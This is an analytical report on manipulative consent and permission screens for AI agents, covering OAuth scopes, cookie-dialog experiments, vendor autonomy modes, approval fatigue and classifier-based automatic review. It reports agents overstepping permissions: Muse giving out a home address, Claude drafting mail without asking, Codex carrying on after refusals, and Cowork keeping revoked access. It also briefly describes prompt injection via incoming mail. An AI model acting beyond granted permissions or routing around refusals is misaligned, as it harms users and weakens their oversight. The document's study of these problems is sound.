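# Manipulative interface design in granting autonomy to AI agents, and how regulators could respond

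## What people grant an AI agent, and what makes a permission screen manipulative

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as sending mail, running commands or buying goods. How much it may do depends on what the person has agreed to. People give or withdraw that agreement on permission screens, such as a request to connect a mailbox, a choice between modes, a prompt about a single purchase, or a menu for taking permission back. The company that offers the agent (the vendor) designs most of these screens, and it often benefits when people say yes.

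Manipulative design is interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if the options were presented fairly. It is commonly called a "dark pattern", a term that dates from 2010, and much of the research on it concerns online shops and cookie banners. People who accept a cookie banner give away data, but those who approve an AI agent's permission screen can also let the agent write to their employer in their name or spend their money.

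### Access, power to act, and freedom from asking

A person grants an AI agent three things, and may grant them all with one tap. The first is access to data and accounts, such as a mailbox or a folder. The second is the power to change things, such as by sending, deleting or paying. The third is the agent's autonomy level, which is how much of this it may do before checking with the person.

What an agent can read, what it can do, and whether it must ask first vary independently. An agent may be able to read every message in a mailbox but not send any, or it may be able to send messages only after showing the user each draft. Two people who connected the same accounts can run quite different risks because one of them turned off the approval requests.

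Even when people grant permissions carefully, they give an agent more access than they had in mind. Someone who opens a mailbox so that an agent can find a flight booking also lets it read emails from their clinic. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, surveyed 115 more, and concluded that permission systems should separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

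Take an invented assistant called Porter, which reads a person's mail, manages a calendar and buys things. Its permissions run roughly from narrow to broad:

| Porter may | Part of the grant | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| See when the calendar is free or busy | Access | Reveals routines, including when nobody is home |
| Edit the mailbox's labels | Slight power to act | Muddles the filing; easy to undo |
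| Read all mail | Access | Exposes health, money and private letters, plus password-reset links for other accounts |
| Add, move and cancel calendar events | Power to act | Missed appointments, invitations to the wrong people |
| Send mail | Power to act | Makes promises or leaks documents in the person's name |
| Buy things, asking each time | Power to act | A bad purchase that the person approves in haste |
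| Delete mail and calendars for good | Power to act | Destroys records that nobody can restore |
| Buy things up to a monthly limit without asking | Freedom from asking | Losses that add up before the person reads a statement |
| Do all of the above without asking | Freedom from asking | One misreading turns into mail, bookings and payments before anyone notices |

The order is only rough, because permissions combine. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives a business example in which an agent is properly authorised to read customer records in one system and to write to a marketing platform in another. When it moves data between them, it uses that data in a way nobody agreed to. Porter has a similar problem at home. Reading mail exposes it to text from strangers, which may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An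 agent that can only read has few ways to carry out those instructions, but if Porter can also send mail, it could follow an instruction to forward the mailbox.

Agents also do harm without an attacker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a September 2026 Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house.

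### The decisions in order

People install Porter because they want something done, and they meet its first requests at installation, before they have seen what it does well or badly. Timing matters to vendors too. Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, a developer guide from a company that sells mail integrations, recommends requesting send access when a user first clicks "send" rather than on day one, because this "raises consent conversion". Here the delay also helps the user, because a request that arrives with the task is easier to judge.

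Next the person connects accounts, usually through OAuth, the common protocol by which one service lets another act on a user's account without sharing the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes what people did before: they gave the other service the password itself. That service then had everything the password opened, and the only way to shut it out was to change the password, which shut out every other service as well. With OAuth, Porter gets into a mailbox like this:

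1. The person presses "Connect mail". Porter sends the browser to the mail provider, along with Porter's identifier and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The provider asks the person to sign in and to agree or refuse. Porter never sees the password.
3. If the person agrees, the provider sends the browser back to Porter with a short-lived code. The standard recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
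4. Porter exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for the permission, and often receives a refresh token too.
5. Porter presents the access token with each request to the mail server. When it expires, Porter can use the refresh token to obtain another, without a new question to the person.

Each item on Porter's list is a scope, a short text string that stands for one range of access. The provider defines the scopes and the vendor chooses which to request, with each added scope widening the request. The standard lets the provider grant less access than the vendor requested, either under its own policy or on the person's instructions, so a consent page doesn't have to be all or nothing.

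Scopes are coarse, so software may have to request more access than it needs. The Gmail list that Google publishes for developers has no scope for drafts alone, and the scope that lets software manage drafts also lets it send mail. The widest calendar scope in Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a programmers' reference page, includes the power to "permanently delete all the calendars you can access". Cronofy, a calendar company, has to explain to alarmed customers that it needs this scope to create calendars and has no code that could delete one. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports that the reference manager Zotero requests full access to every file in a user's Google Drive, though its integration only reads and edits citations in particular documents. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes the problem to the structure of the protocol, in which a scope covers a kind of operation ("send mail")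 rather than a particular task ("send this reply to my landlord"). A broad request is therefore weak evidence of manipulation until someone has checked whether a narrower scope would have been enough.

Google puts the Gmail scope for sending mail in its middle tier, "sensitive", and the scopes for reading mail, or even just the headers, in its top tier, "restricted". This ranking is odd for agents, and seems to reflect how much data an app could expose more than what it could do in someone's name. It also leaves out the agent's level of autonomy. Once Porter has the scope for sending, Porter's own software controls whether the person sees each message first, and the person chooses that setting on a screen designed solely by the vendor.

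This makes the choice of mode the most important decision in the sequence, and a default, the setting that applies if the person does nothing, often decides it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements in current systems: the person approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or the person writes reusable rules in advance. Under automatic review, software rather than the person decides whether each action may go ahead.

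If the person has kept the decision, the agent later shows approval prompts, each about one action. By then the message is written or the price is known, so the person has the best information they will get. But they have probably turned to something else, and people pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Vendors also have a fair objection to adding more prompts. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the software company Stormly, told ITPro that a pop-up at every intermediate step "would make agents almost pointless".

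Many prompts offer an "Always allow" option, which turns approval of one action into a rule for all later actions of that kind. A person who has just approved nine calendar changes may choose it because they trust Porter with the calendar or because they are tired of being asked, and the click is the same in either case. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, a person who stops Porter at one dubious shop may find it trying the next.

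The last step is revocation, taking back a permission already granted, and the controls for it can be in several places. The autonomy level is in Porter's settings, the mailbox access is with the mail provider, and the stored card may be somewhere else. Deleting the app does not by itself cancel a token, and ITPro notes that a token may stay valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind it.

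### When steering becomes manipulation

Every screen that presents a choice also frames it. *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, starts from this point and adds that many framings are helpful. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) places manipulative design in a grey zone between legitimate persuasion on one side and coercion or deception on the other. Three ordinary practices are similar enough to manipulative design to be confused with it.

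Persuading someone means giving them reasons they can weigh. The message "Porter can add your train times by itself if it can read your mail" is persuasion, as long as it is true and declining is as easy as accepting.

A plain default is harder to classify. Something has to apply when the person does nothing, and a default can serve people well. The Dutch consumer authority (ACM, 2023) gives the standard example of employers who enrol staff in a retirement savings plan unless they opt out, which raises participation. But Brenncke counts preselected options among the typical dark patterns. The sensible dividing line is whether the person can see the default and change it with about as much effort as keeping it. A default that meets this condition isn't manipulative, though it may still be too risky, for example if it lets Porter spend money without asking from the start.

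Honest friction slows a choice down on purpose. If Porter makes the person type the monthly limit before it may buy without asking, that burdens one option, but reasonably, because the step is proportionate to the harm and comes just before it. Three extra pages before the "disconnect" button protect the person from very little. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler calls this kind of friction "sludge". Gunawan (2026), in *Dark Patterns and the AI Era (and Enforcement)*, contrasts it with Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard that good design should help people choose better "as judged by themselves".

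A permission screen can usefully be called manipulative if it hides or distorts one option or makes it harder to choose, and if people would choose differently on a neutral screen, where the same options are equally prominent, evenhandedly worded and equally easy to select.

Anyone can check the first part by looking at the screen. Porter's screen hides an option if "Allow everything" is a bright button and "Ask me first" sits under "More settings". It distorts an option if it labels "Ask me first" as "limited mode". It burdens an option if refusing takes four taps and accepting takes one, or if the question returns every morning until the user says yes. The California Privacy Protection Agency suggests that businesses ask similar questions, listed by the law firm Mintz (2024), such as whether the path to "no" is longer than the path to "yes" and whether the more private choice takes more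 time.

The second part requires comparing the vendor's screen with a neutral one. Suppose that 1,000 people, picked at random, see the vendor's screen and 620 let Porter buy without asking, while another 1,000 see a neutral screen and 380 do. The vendor's design then accounts for about 240 grants per thousand people, though nobody can tell which 240. The neutral screen must keep any accurate warning about the risk and any friction that the risk justifies, or honest friction would be mistaken for manipulation. A screen is manipulative only if it meets both parts. A clumsy layout that changes nobody's choice is not manipulative, and neither is a true, vivid sentence that changes many choices, which is persuasion. When no experiment exists for the screen in question, results from similar screens have to be used for the second part, with some loss of confidence. A deeper difficulty is that people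 who have never used an agent may not yet have a settled view of how much it should do, so a neutral screen cannot reveal one.

Definitions differ on whether open pressure counts as manipulation. Brenncke excludes coercion because removing an option would sway even a perfectly rational person and doesn't exploit a bias. Gunawan reads the EU's Digital Services Act more broadly, so that it also covers designs such as nagging, where users give in for reasons they can see. The broader reading suits permission screens better. If Porter won't sort mail until the user also lets it buy things, it openly makes it harder to refuse, and most people would answer differently if they could grant the two permissions separately.

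Under this test, a screen can be manipulative whatever its designer intended. Some definitions do depend on the designer's state of mind. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write of interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users". Proving that knowledge takes internal messages or testimony, which outsiders rarely have. There may also be no culpable designer. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) points out that companies adjust their interfaces through cheap online experiments. A vendor that tests two versions of a screen and keeps whichever gets more acceptances can end up with a manipulative one that nobody set out to build. For this reason, legal definitions often depend on effect. The EU's definition, which Brenncke quotes, covers practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". Under California's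 regulation, which Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces, intent is a factor but "not determinative".

### What the vendor stands to gain and lose

Every question Porter asks stops the task until someone answers. Broader permissions therefore let Porter complete more tasks, so people use it more and have more reason to keep paying for it. Broader permissions also give the vendor data about what people read, plan and buy. If the vendor takes a commission on purchases, it earns money each time Porter uses its permission to buy without asking. Users also benefit from completed tasks, but they benefit much less from the data and commissions, so the screens for permissions that produce those deserve the most suspicion.

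Vendors also have incentives to request less access. Google tells developers that users "more readily grant access to limited, clearly described scopes", so a vendor that asks for too much can end up with no connection at all. Google also requires extra verification for its broader scopes, and a security assessment from any company that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it. After an incident, a vendor may face liability and lose trust. Vaibhav Antil, head of the privacy company Privado, told ITPro to expect a major public failure that will push enterprises to demand more controls from vendors. Enterprises have this leverage because they buy in bulk and have staff to read the settings, whereas a person who installs Porter on a phone can do little to press the vendor beyond deleting it.

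The two sets of incentives also differ in timing. A redesigned screen that wins more grants can raise usage figures within days. Harm from an overly broad permission is rare and comes later, and it may fall on the user or on someone who received a message Porter should never have sent. A team that tunes its screens by acceptance rate will see the gain but may never connect the harm to the screen.

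## What experiments with consent dialogs and similar screens measured

Finding out whether people would choose differently on a neutral screen requires an experiment. Researchers have run many on consent dialogs, the banners and windows in which websites ask to store cookies (small files that let companies recognise a visitor) or to use personal data. Researchers usually report the difference between two versions in percentage points. If 50% of people accept one version and 72% accept another, the difference is 22 points.

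### Boxes ticked in advance

For *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping website responded to its consent dialog between November 2018 and March 2019. In one of three experiments, they tested nine versions of the dialog, each on about 4,000 people. Some versions listed the purposes of the cookies, or the companies behind them, with a tick box for each and a button to submit the choice.

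When the boxes were already ticked, around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors allowed everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did. These shares count every visitor, including those who never touched the dialog. The same experiment's figures of 83.55% for ticked boxes and 0.16% for empty ones count only visitors who either allowed everything or refused everything, which leaves 1,380 people in one condition and 1,239 in the other. Quoting these figures as the effect on all visitors greatly overstates it.

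Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent dialogs, gave the researchers about three million answers from 2,000 other websites. On those sites, 98.84% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. The websites chose their own settings, so this isn't an experiment, but the difference is in the same direction.

The same click gave consent in one version of the dialog and refused it in the other. Half of those who answered did so within seven or eight seconds. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked said the dialog was distracting them from the website. Many people seem to click whatever closes a dialog, which counts as agreement when the boxes are already ticked.

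### Refuse buttons that people have to look for

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent dialogs on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. It checked them against three minimal conditions for complying with the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation: consent had to take a deliberate act, refusing had to take no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the websites met all three. Half of the 680 had no button for refusing everything.

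They then tested the effect of hiding that button. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted consent dialogs into the websites they visited in daily life. Each person answered eight designs, four times each. Moving "Reject all" from the first page to a second page behind a link raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) for dialogs that blocked the website, and by 23.1 points for banners that left it usable. The paper prints an interval of 16.3 to 23.0 for the second estimate, which is probably a misprint because it excludes the estimate. In 93.1% of cases, people never went past the first page.

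The study had only forty participants. Most were young, university-educated and on a computer science department's mailing list, so they were probably better than average at finding a hidden button.

Other researchers have measured smaller effects, or none. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Grassl and colleagues, 2021, reissued in 2025) reports an experiment in which people visited eight supposedly independent news websites. The sites' consent dialogs used every combination of a preselected answer, a highlighted answer and a hidden refusal. According to *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), this experiment had 228 UK participants and detected no significant effect of hiding the refusal. But 94% of people consented on the manipulative designs, against 53% on "bright" ones that made refusing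 the easy choice. If nearly everyone accepts anyway, hiding the refusal can change few people's decisions.

In the most realistic experiment, reported in *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited US internet users. For a week, the users' browsers showed one of six dialogs whenever they reached a new website. The software carried out each choice where technically possible, so the answers had consequences. When the dialog showed all options and favoured none, 61% accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind the settings reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on websites the researchers had asked people to visit.

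Those percentages could be percentage points or shares of the original rejection rate. At most 39% of people rejected cookies on the neutral dialog in ordinary browsing, so a relative fall of 9.4% would be less than four points. Either way, the effect is smaller than the one Nouwens and colleagues found, though Farronato and colleagues found no stronger effect among the designs they tested. Varying the dialogs also made people less consistent, raising the share who answered differently on different websites from 30.8% to 68.9%.

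Many people gave no explicit answer. Closing the dialog was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, after accepting everything, and 52.2% of participants believed that closing it rejected the cookies. Most US websites treat it as acceptance. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes similar behaviour in the logs of a supplier that serves more than 6,000 websites. People ignored the dialog or accepted when refusing took several clicks, but they clicked an "X" in the corner when that counted as refusal.

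### What has changed since 2020

Refuse buttons have become easier to find in some places. The supplier in those logs added a one-click "Reject All" button and later gave it the same colour as "Accept All". French case law now requires a way to refuse on the first page. Dialogs with a refuse button can still steer users towards accepting. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis by Krisam and colleagues of 500 leading German websites, in which 86% of the dialogs that offered a refusal used visual emphasis to favour acceptance. In the United States, Farronato and colleagues still describe the most common design as one that hides the refusal option and makes acceptance the default.

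If a rule forces vendors to show the refuse button and they use colour to steer users instead, the evidence so far suggests that colour will sway users less than hiding the button did. Farronato and colleagues found that greying out the alternatives to "accept all" raised acceptance by less than 2%.

Findings by Bielova and colleagues complicate this. Working with the French data protection authority, they showed six designs to 3,947 people in France and found that highlighting the *refuse* button had a substantial effect. People who had seen a dialog designed to steer their choice also answered a later, neutral one differently, so the design's influence lasted at least for a short time. Anyone testing permission screens would therefore get a distorted baseline from a neutral screen if participants had just seen a steered one.

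### Signing up for something that costs money

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested a choice that, unlike accepting cookies, seemed to cost money. They falsely told American adults that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan that would charge them monthly after a free trial. A control group could simply accept or decline, and 11% accepted.

In the mild version, people chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Those who chose "Other options" then had to pick a line saying that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. Acceptance was 26%. The aggressive version started with the same screens, then made people who still declined sit through up to three pages of text with ten-second countdowns, followed by a last prompt asking them to confirm. Acceptance was 42%, or 37% if people who quit the survey are counted as declining.

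The mild version is more attractive to a vendor. It more than doubled acceptance and left people's mood about the same as in the control group, whereas the aggressive version made people angry and led 11.1% of them to quit the survey. A company that tracks only complaints and departures would see little effect from the mild version.

A follow-up experiment with 3,777 people varied the designs and the price. When the plan was $38.99 a month, 17.3% accepted it, compared with 19.8% at $8.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some people also answered whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, a double negative. Of these, 33.4% said yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of those who accepted knew they had done so.

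Manipulation raised acceptance more among people with less schooling. It raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among those with at most a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

### Permission requests on phones

Phone permissions resemble agent permissions more closely than cookie consent does, because refusing a phone permission can disable a feature the person wants. The best-known studies of phone permissions mostly examined attention, explanations and regret rather than manipulative layouts.

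*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) studied the lists of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app, surveying 308 users and observing another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Porter's opening request appears at a similar moment to these lists.

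Tan and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users about permission requests that appear while an app is running. People were significantly more likely to approve a request if it included the developer's explanation. This may be ordinary persuasion, but the developer wants the permission, and users can seldom check the explanation.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used the permissions they already had, and asked the owners about it afterwards. At least 80% of the owners would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. An agent with standing access to a mailbox could likewise use it in ways the owner would want to block.

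### Which design elements matter most

The table lists the elements roughly in order of measured effect. The order of neighbouring rows is uncertain because the studies differ in their participants, their starting rates and which people they count.

| Design element | Measured effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | About 30 points on phones and 10 on computers, counting all visitors (Utz and colleagues) | Strong; large field experiment |
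| Refuse button missing from the first page | 22 to 23 points (Nouwens and colleagues); less in Farronato and colleagues | Good on direction, poor on size |
| Confusing wording | About 17 in 100 accepted without knowing it (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | Good, for one double-negative question |
| More screens before a refusal counts | 12 to 16 points beyond the mild version (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | Fair; delays and wording changed together |
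| Highlighted accept button | From under 2% (Farronato and colleagues) to 12 points (Utz and colleagues) | Conflicting |
| Order of the options | Up to 3.8% (Farronato and colleagues) | Good |
| Ordinary changes of wording | Close to nothing (Utz and colleagues) | Weak test |
| Asking more often | No significant effect on each answer (Farronato and colleagues) | Good for cookies |

The 12-point difference for colour comes from mobile visitors who saw a dialog with only an "Accept" button, so the alternative was to ignore it. When the dialog also had a refuse button, 79% of those who answered accepted with highlighting and 72% without, according to the summary by Bielova and colleagues. They note that nobody tested this second difference for statistical significance.

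The ranking does not include position because position mainly affects whether people respond at all. In the German experiment, 37.1% of visitors responded to a dialog at the bottom left and 2.9% to a bar at the top.

The wording result deserves little weight. Utz and colleagues compared "this site uses cookies" with "this site collects your data" on a dialog whose boxes all started unticked. Whatever the text, at most 0.1% of people accepted everything, so better wording could hardly have lowered acceptance further.

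Repeated asking may matter more than the last row suggests. Farronato and colleagues compared people who saw a dialog at most every ten minutes with people who saw one at most every hour, and each new dialog concerned a new website. Nagging instead repeats the same question until the person agrees. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of agreeing each day, independent of earlier answers. After a week, 52% will have agreed (1 − 0.9⁷). The true figure would be lower because some people will refuse every time. But the total can still grow even if each request is no more persuasive than the last.

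### From percentage points to people

Suppose a million people reach the screen on which Porter asks to act without checking first. A neutral version of the screen shows "Allow" and "Ask me first" side by side, but the vendor moves "Ask me first" behind a link called "More options". The number of extra grants is the difference between the two versions in the share of people who choose "Allow", multiplied by a million.

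Applying the 22-point effect from Nouwens and colleagues gives 1,000,000 × 0.22 = 220,000 people, with a confidence interval of 149,000 to 290,000. The result for ordinary browsing in Farronato and colleagues gives 94,000 if it is in percentage points and everyone diverted from refusing goes on to allow. If it is a relative fall, it gives at most about 37,000. A forecast for Porter would therefore range from tens of thousands to nearly 300,000, without adjusting for the difference between cookies and agents.

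The estimate depends as much on whom we count. For ticked boxes, the effect on all visitors implies 100,000 to 300,000 extra grants per million, while the effect on people who gave an all-or-nothing answer implies about 834,000. The lower range is right for websites, because visitors can ignore a cookie banner. Nobody can ignore a setup screen that blocks everything until they answer, so the figure there would be higher. It is hard to say how much higher, because people who are forced to answer may differ from those who answered by choice.

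A design can also add grants only from people who would refuse on a neutral screen. If 85% of people shown that screen would let Porter act without asking, no design can add more than 150,000 grants per million people.

### How far the results carry over to agents

Cookies do little that a visitor can see, while a permission lets Porter do what the person installed it for. More people may therefore agree to a permission than to cookies on a neutral screen, and with good reason, which leaves fewer people whose choice manipulation could change.

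A real benefit also makes people feel they would lose more by refusing. In the German survey, 28 of 94 people thought, usually wrongly, that declining cookies would keep them out of the website. Someone who fears that Porter won't work without access to the mailbox may well be right, and a vendor can exploit that fear by leaving unclear which features need which permission. Manipulative permission screens for agents could exploit the fear of losing a feature more than the user's hurry to clear the screen.

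Higher stakes might also make people more careful. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues report in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* that sceptics claim motivated consumers will protect themselves, so regulation is unnecessary. The German experiment gives this claim some support. About as many people refused when it took five or six extra clicks as on the simplest version, so those who really wanted to refuse made the effort.

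The price experiment counts against the sceptics, because a charge more than four times as high produced no significant fall in acceptance. The test is imperfect, though, because the charge came only after a free month, and 73.7% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel by then. But an agent's risks are also delayed, and they are less certain than a bill. I expect high stakes to make people more attentive when the screen shows a price or describes an irreversible action, and to have little effect when it refers to "full access".

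*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt acceptance rates as a measure in cookie experiments: people may accept out of habit, and participants may trust the researchers to protect their data. Both would inflate acceptance on every version of a dialog. They would affect the difference between versions less, although a high starting rate leaves less room for a difference to appear.

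The effect of defaults should carry over to agent settings, because people have more reason to leave a setting alone with an unfamiliar agent than with a familiar cookie banner. The effect of hiding an option should carry over too, because people can't choose an option they haven't found. Both should also do more lasting damage, because a person may set Porter's autonomy level once and keep it for years.

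A permissive default is sometimes acceptable. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, among dialogs that ask website by website, the best for consumers shows every option plainly and treats closing the dialog as acceptance. Most people in their experiment accepted anyway, and a mistaken acceptance did them little harm. The same reasoning might justify letting Porter see when a calendar is free, but it doesn't justify permission to delete things permanently, because the harm from one mistaken grant can outweigh the time saved by many convenient ones.

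Nouwens and colleagues found that listing purposes or companies on the first page of a consent dialog lowered acceptance of everything by 9 to 20 percentage points. With an agent, separate switches might lead more people to grant some access, because someone who would refuse a bundle of mail and payments may allow the calendar alone. More people could then use the agent even as fewer choose "allow everything".

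Wording, such as a "recommended" label, may also influence people more on agent permission screens than it did on cookie banners. Most people have seen hundreds of cookie banners and answer them out of habit, but few have such a habit for agents yet.

The finding that the frequency of dialogs made no difference is the least applicable to AI agents, because participants saw at most one dialog every ten minutes, each on a different website, while an agent can ask for permission several times a minute during a task.

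## How today's agents ask for permission, and how people respond

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend towards either asking for permission several times a minute, which soon wears people out, or never asking, which gives people no say. In May and June 2026 they tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's were the chatbot Claude and Cowork, an agent that works with files on a person's computer. OpenAI's were ChatGPT, its "agent mode", which operates a browser on a remote machine, and the coding agent Codex. They opened new accounts, connected a test mailbox or folder where they could, and set tasks, such as sending an email, under every available setting. Then they revoked the permission to see whether access ended.

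In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked before every action covered by a permission, and there appeared to be no way to approve actions in advance. Agent mode, which users could switch to within the same app, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and told Anthropic about it on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool. The label implies that Claude will ask first, so people who rely on it can't tell which actions they will be asked about. In this case the harm is small, because the draft is unsent and someone who has asked for one presumably wants it.

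Users could not revoke Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it in a session. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session still had it when reopened, although the warning on the permission request suggested otherwise. Codex was more open about its automatic review, which was a visible setting and off by default, but users could apply it only to every tool in the session or to none.

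Michael and Roesner studied only five products from two companies and could observe them only from outside. The products have since changed.

### What the vendors offer now

ChatGPT has moved furthest from what they saw. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for connected apps, and the default lets ChatGPT take low-risk actions without asking. The table shows the main choices in four current products, according to the vendors' documentation.

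| Product | Choices | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Always ask; allow reading; allow low-risk actions; allow all actions (for some single apps or accounts) | Low-risk actions go ahead |
| Codex | The person answers prompts; automatic review; no prompts | The person answers prompts |
| Claude Code | Manual; several intermediate modes; automatic review; no checks | Automatic review |
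| Claude in Chrome, Cowork side panel | Manually approve; automatically approve; skip all approvals | Automatic review |

The ChatGPT default seems a sensible compromise, but what it permits depends on which actions OpenAI counts as low-risk. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase *may* need more review. The approval card for a single action can also include "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow".

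Users have less flexibility over what an agent can access than over how autonomously it acts. OAuth allows partial grants, but OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that users who leave some Google permissions unticked may see a message that ChatGPT needs all of them, and tells them to go back and choose "Select all".

OpenAI's Codex asks fewer questions because it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read and edit files and run commands. By default, it asks for permission only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. It also asks before some actions in connected apps, and always before those marked as destructive, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*.

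Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an agent that works in the person's own browser. Anthropic has renamed its "Ask before acting" mode "Manually approve" and its "Act without asking" mode "Skip all approvals". The first change makes asking sound like a chore, while the second is arguably a franker warning than the old name. Whatever mode the person chooses and whatever they have allowed, Claude may not take certain actions, such as making purchases or permanently deleting messages.

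### What people do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The percentage alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees from Codex, and OpenAI doesn't take this as a sign of inattention. An approval rate is hard to interpret unless we know how many requests should have been refused.

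Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. The contrast with commands is striking, but rejecting a plan usually means asking for a better one, while rejecting a command means stopping something. The option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. Still, the figure shows that the same users engage when they are asked once, before the work starts, about something they have an opinion on. It is therefore a pity that Claude in Chrome has dropped this step from its newer side panel. The older panel shows a plan with the websites Claude intends to use, but the newer one goes straight to work and, in manual mode, asks about each action.

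The number of people who arrange not to be asked is better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer) or used the mode that skips all checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python", which amounts to approving any program the agent writes.

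Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission prompts. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

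However, three quarters of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. More than half (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so Porter could do very little for them. And 22.4% refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time. A default that suits the majority will therefore be wrong for a substantial minority who have thought about what they want.

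Refusing a request doesn't always feel effective. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found a legitimate alternative or a way round the refusal.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people in the United States, not just programmers, to train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer always, this once, not this time or never. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

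People shared too much far more often than too little. When they wrongly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. They were more guarded with data they recognised as sensitive, choosing "always share" for 22% of requests about finance, compared with 56% of those about entertainment. The assistant was imaginary and no real data was at risk, so these rates may not hold in real use.

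Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts each person's answers, so that an agent would need to ask less often. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. These figures measure how often the model matched what the person would have clicked, so a model could score perfectly and still share too much on behalf of people who share too much themselves.

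Asking users for general rules in advance may not solve the problem. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions and found that rules written by users blocked less overreach than either prompts or automatic review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

### People against automatic review

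Anthropic calls automatic review "auto mode". Any rules the person has written apply first. Reading files and editing them within the project normally go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the person's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

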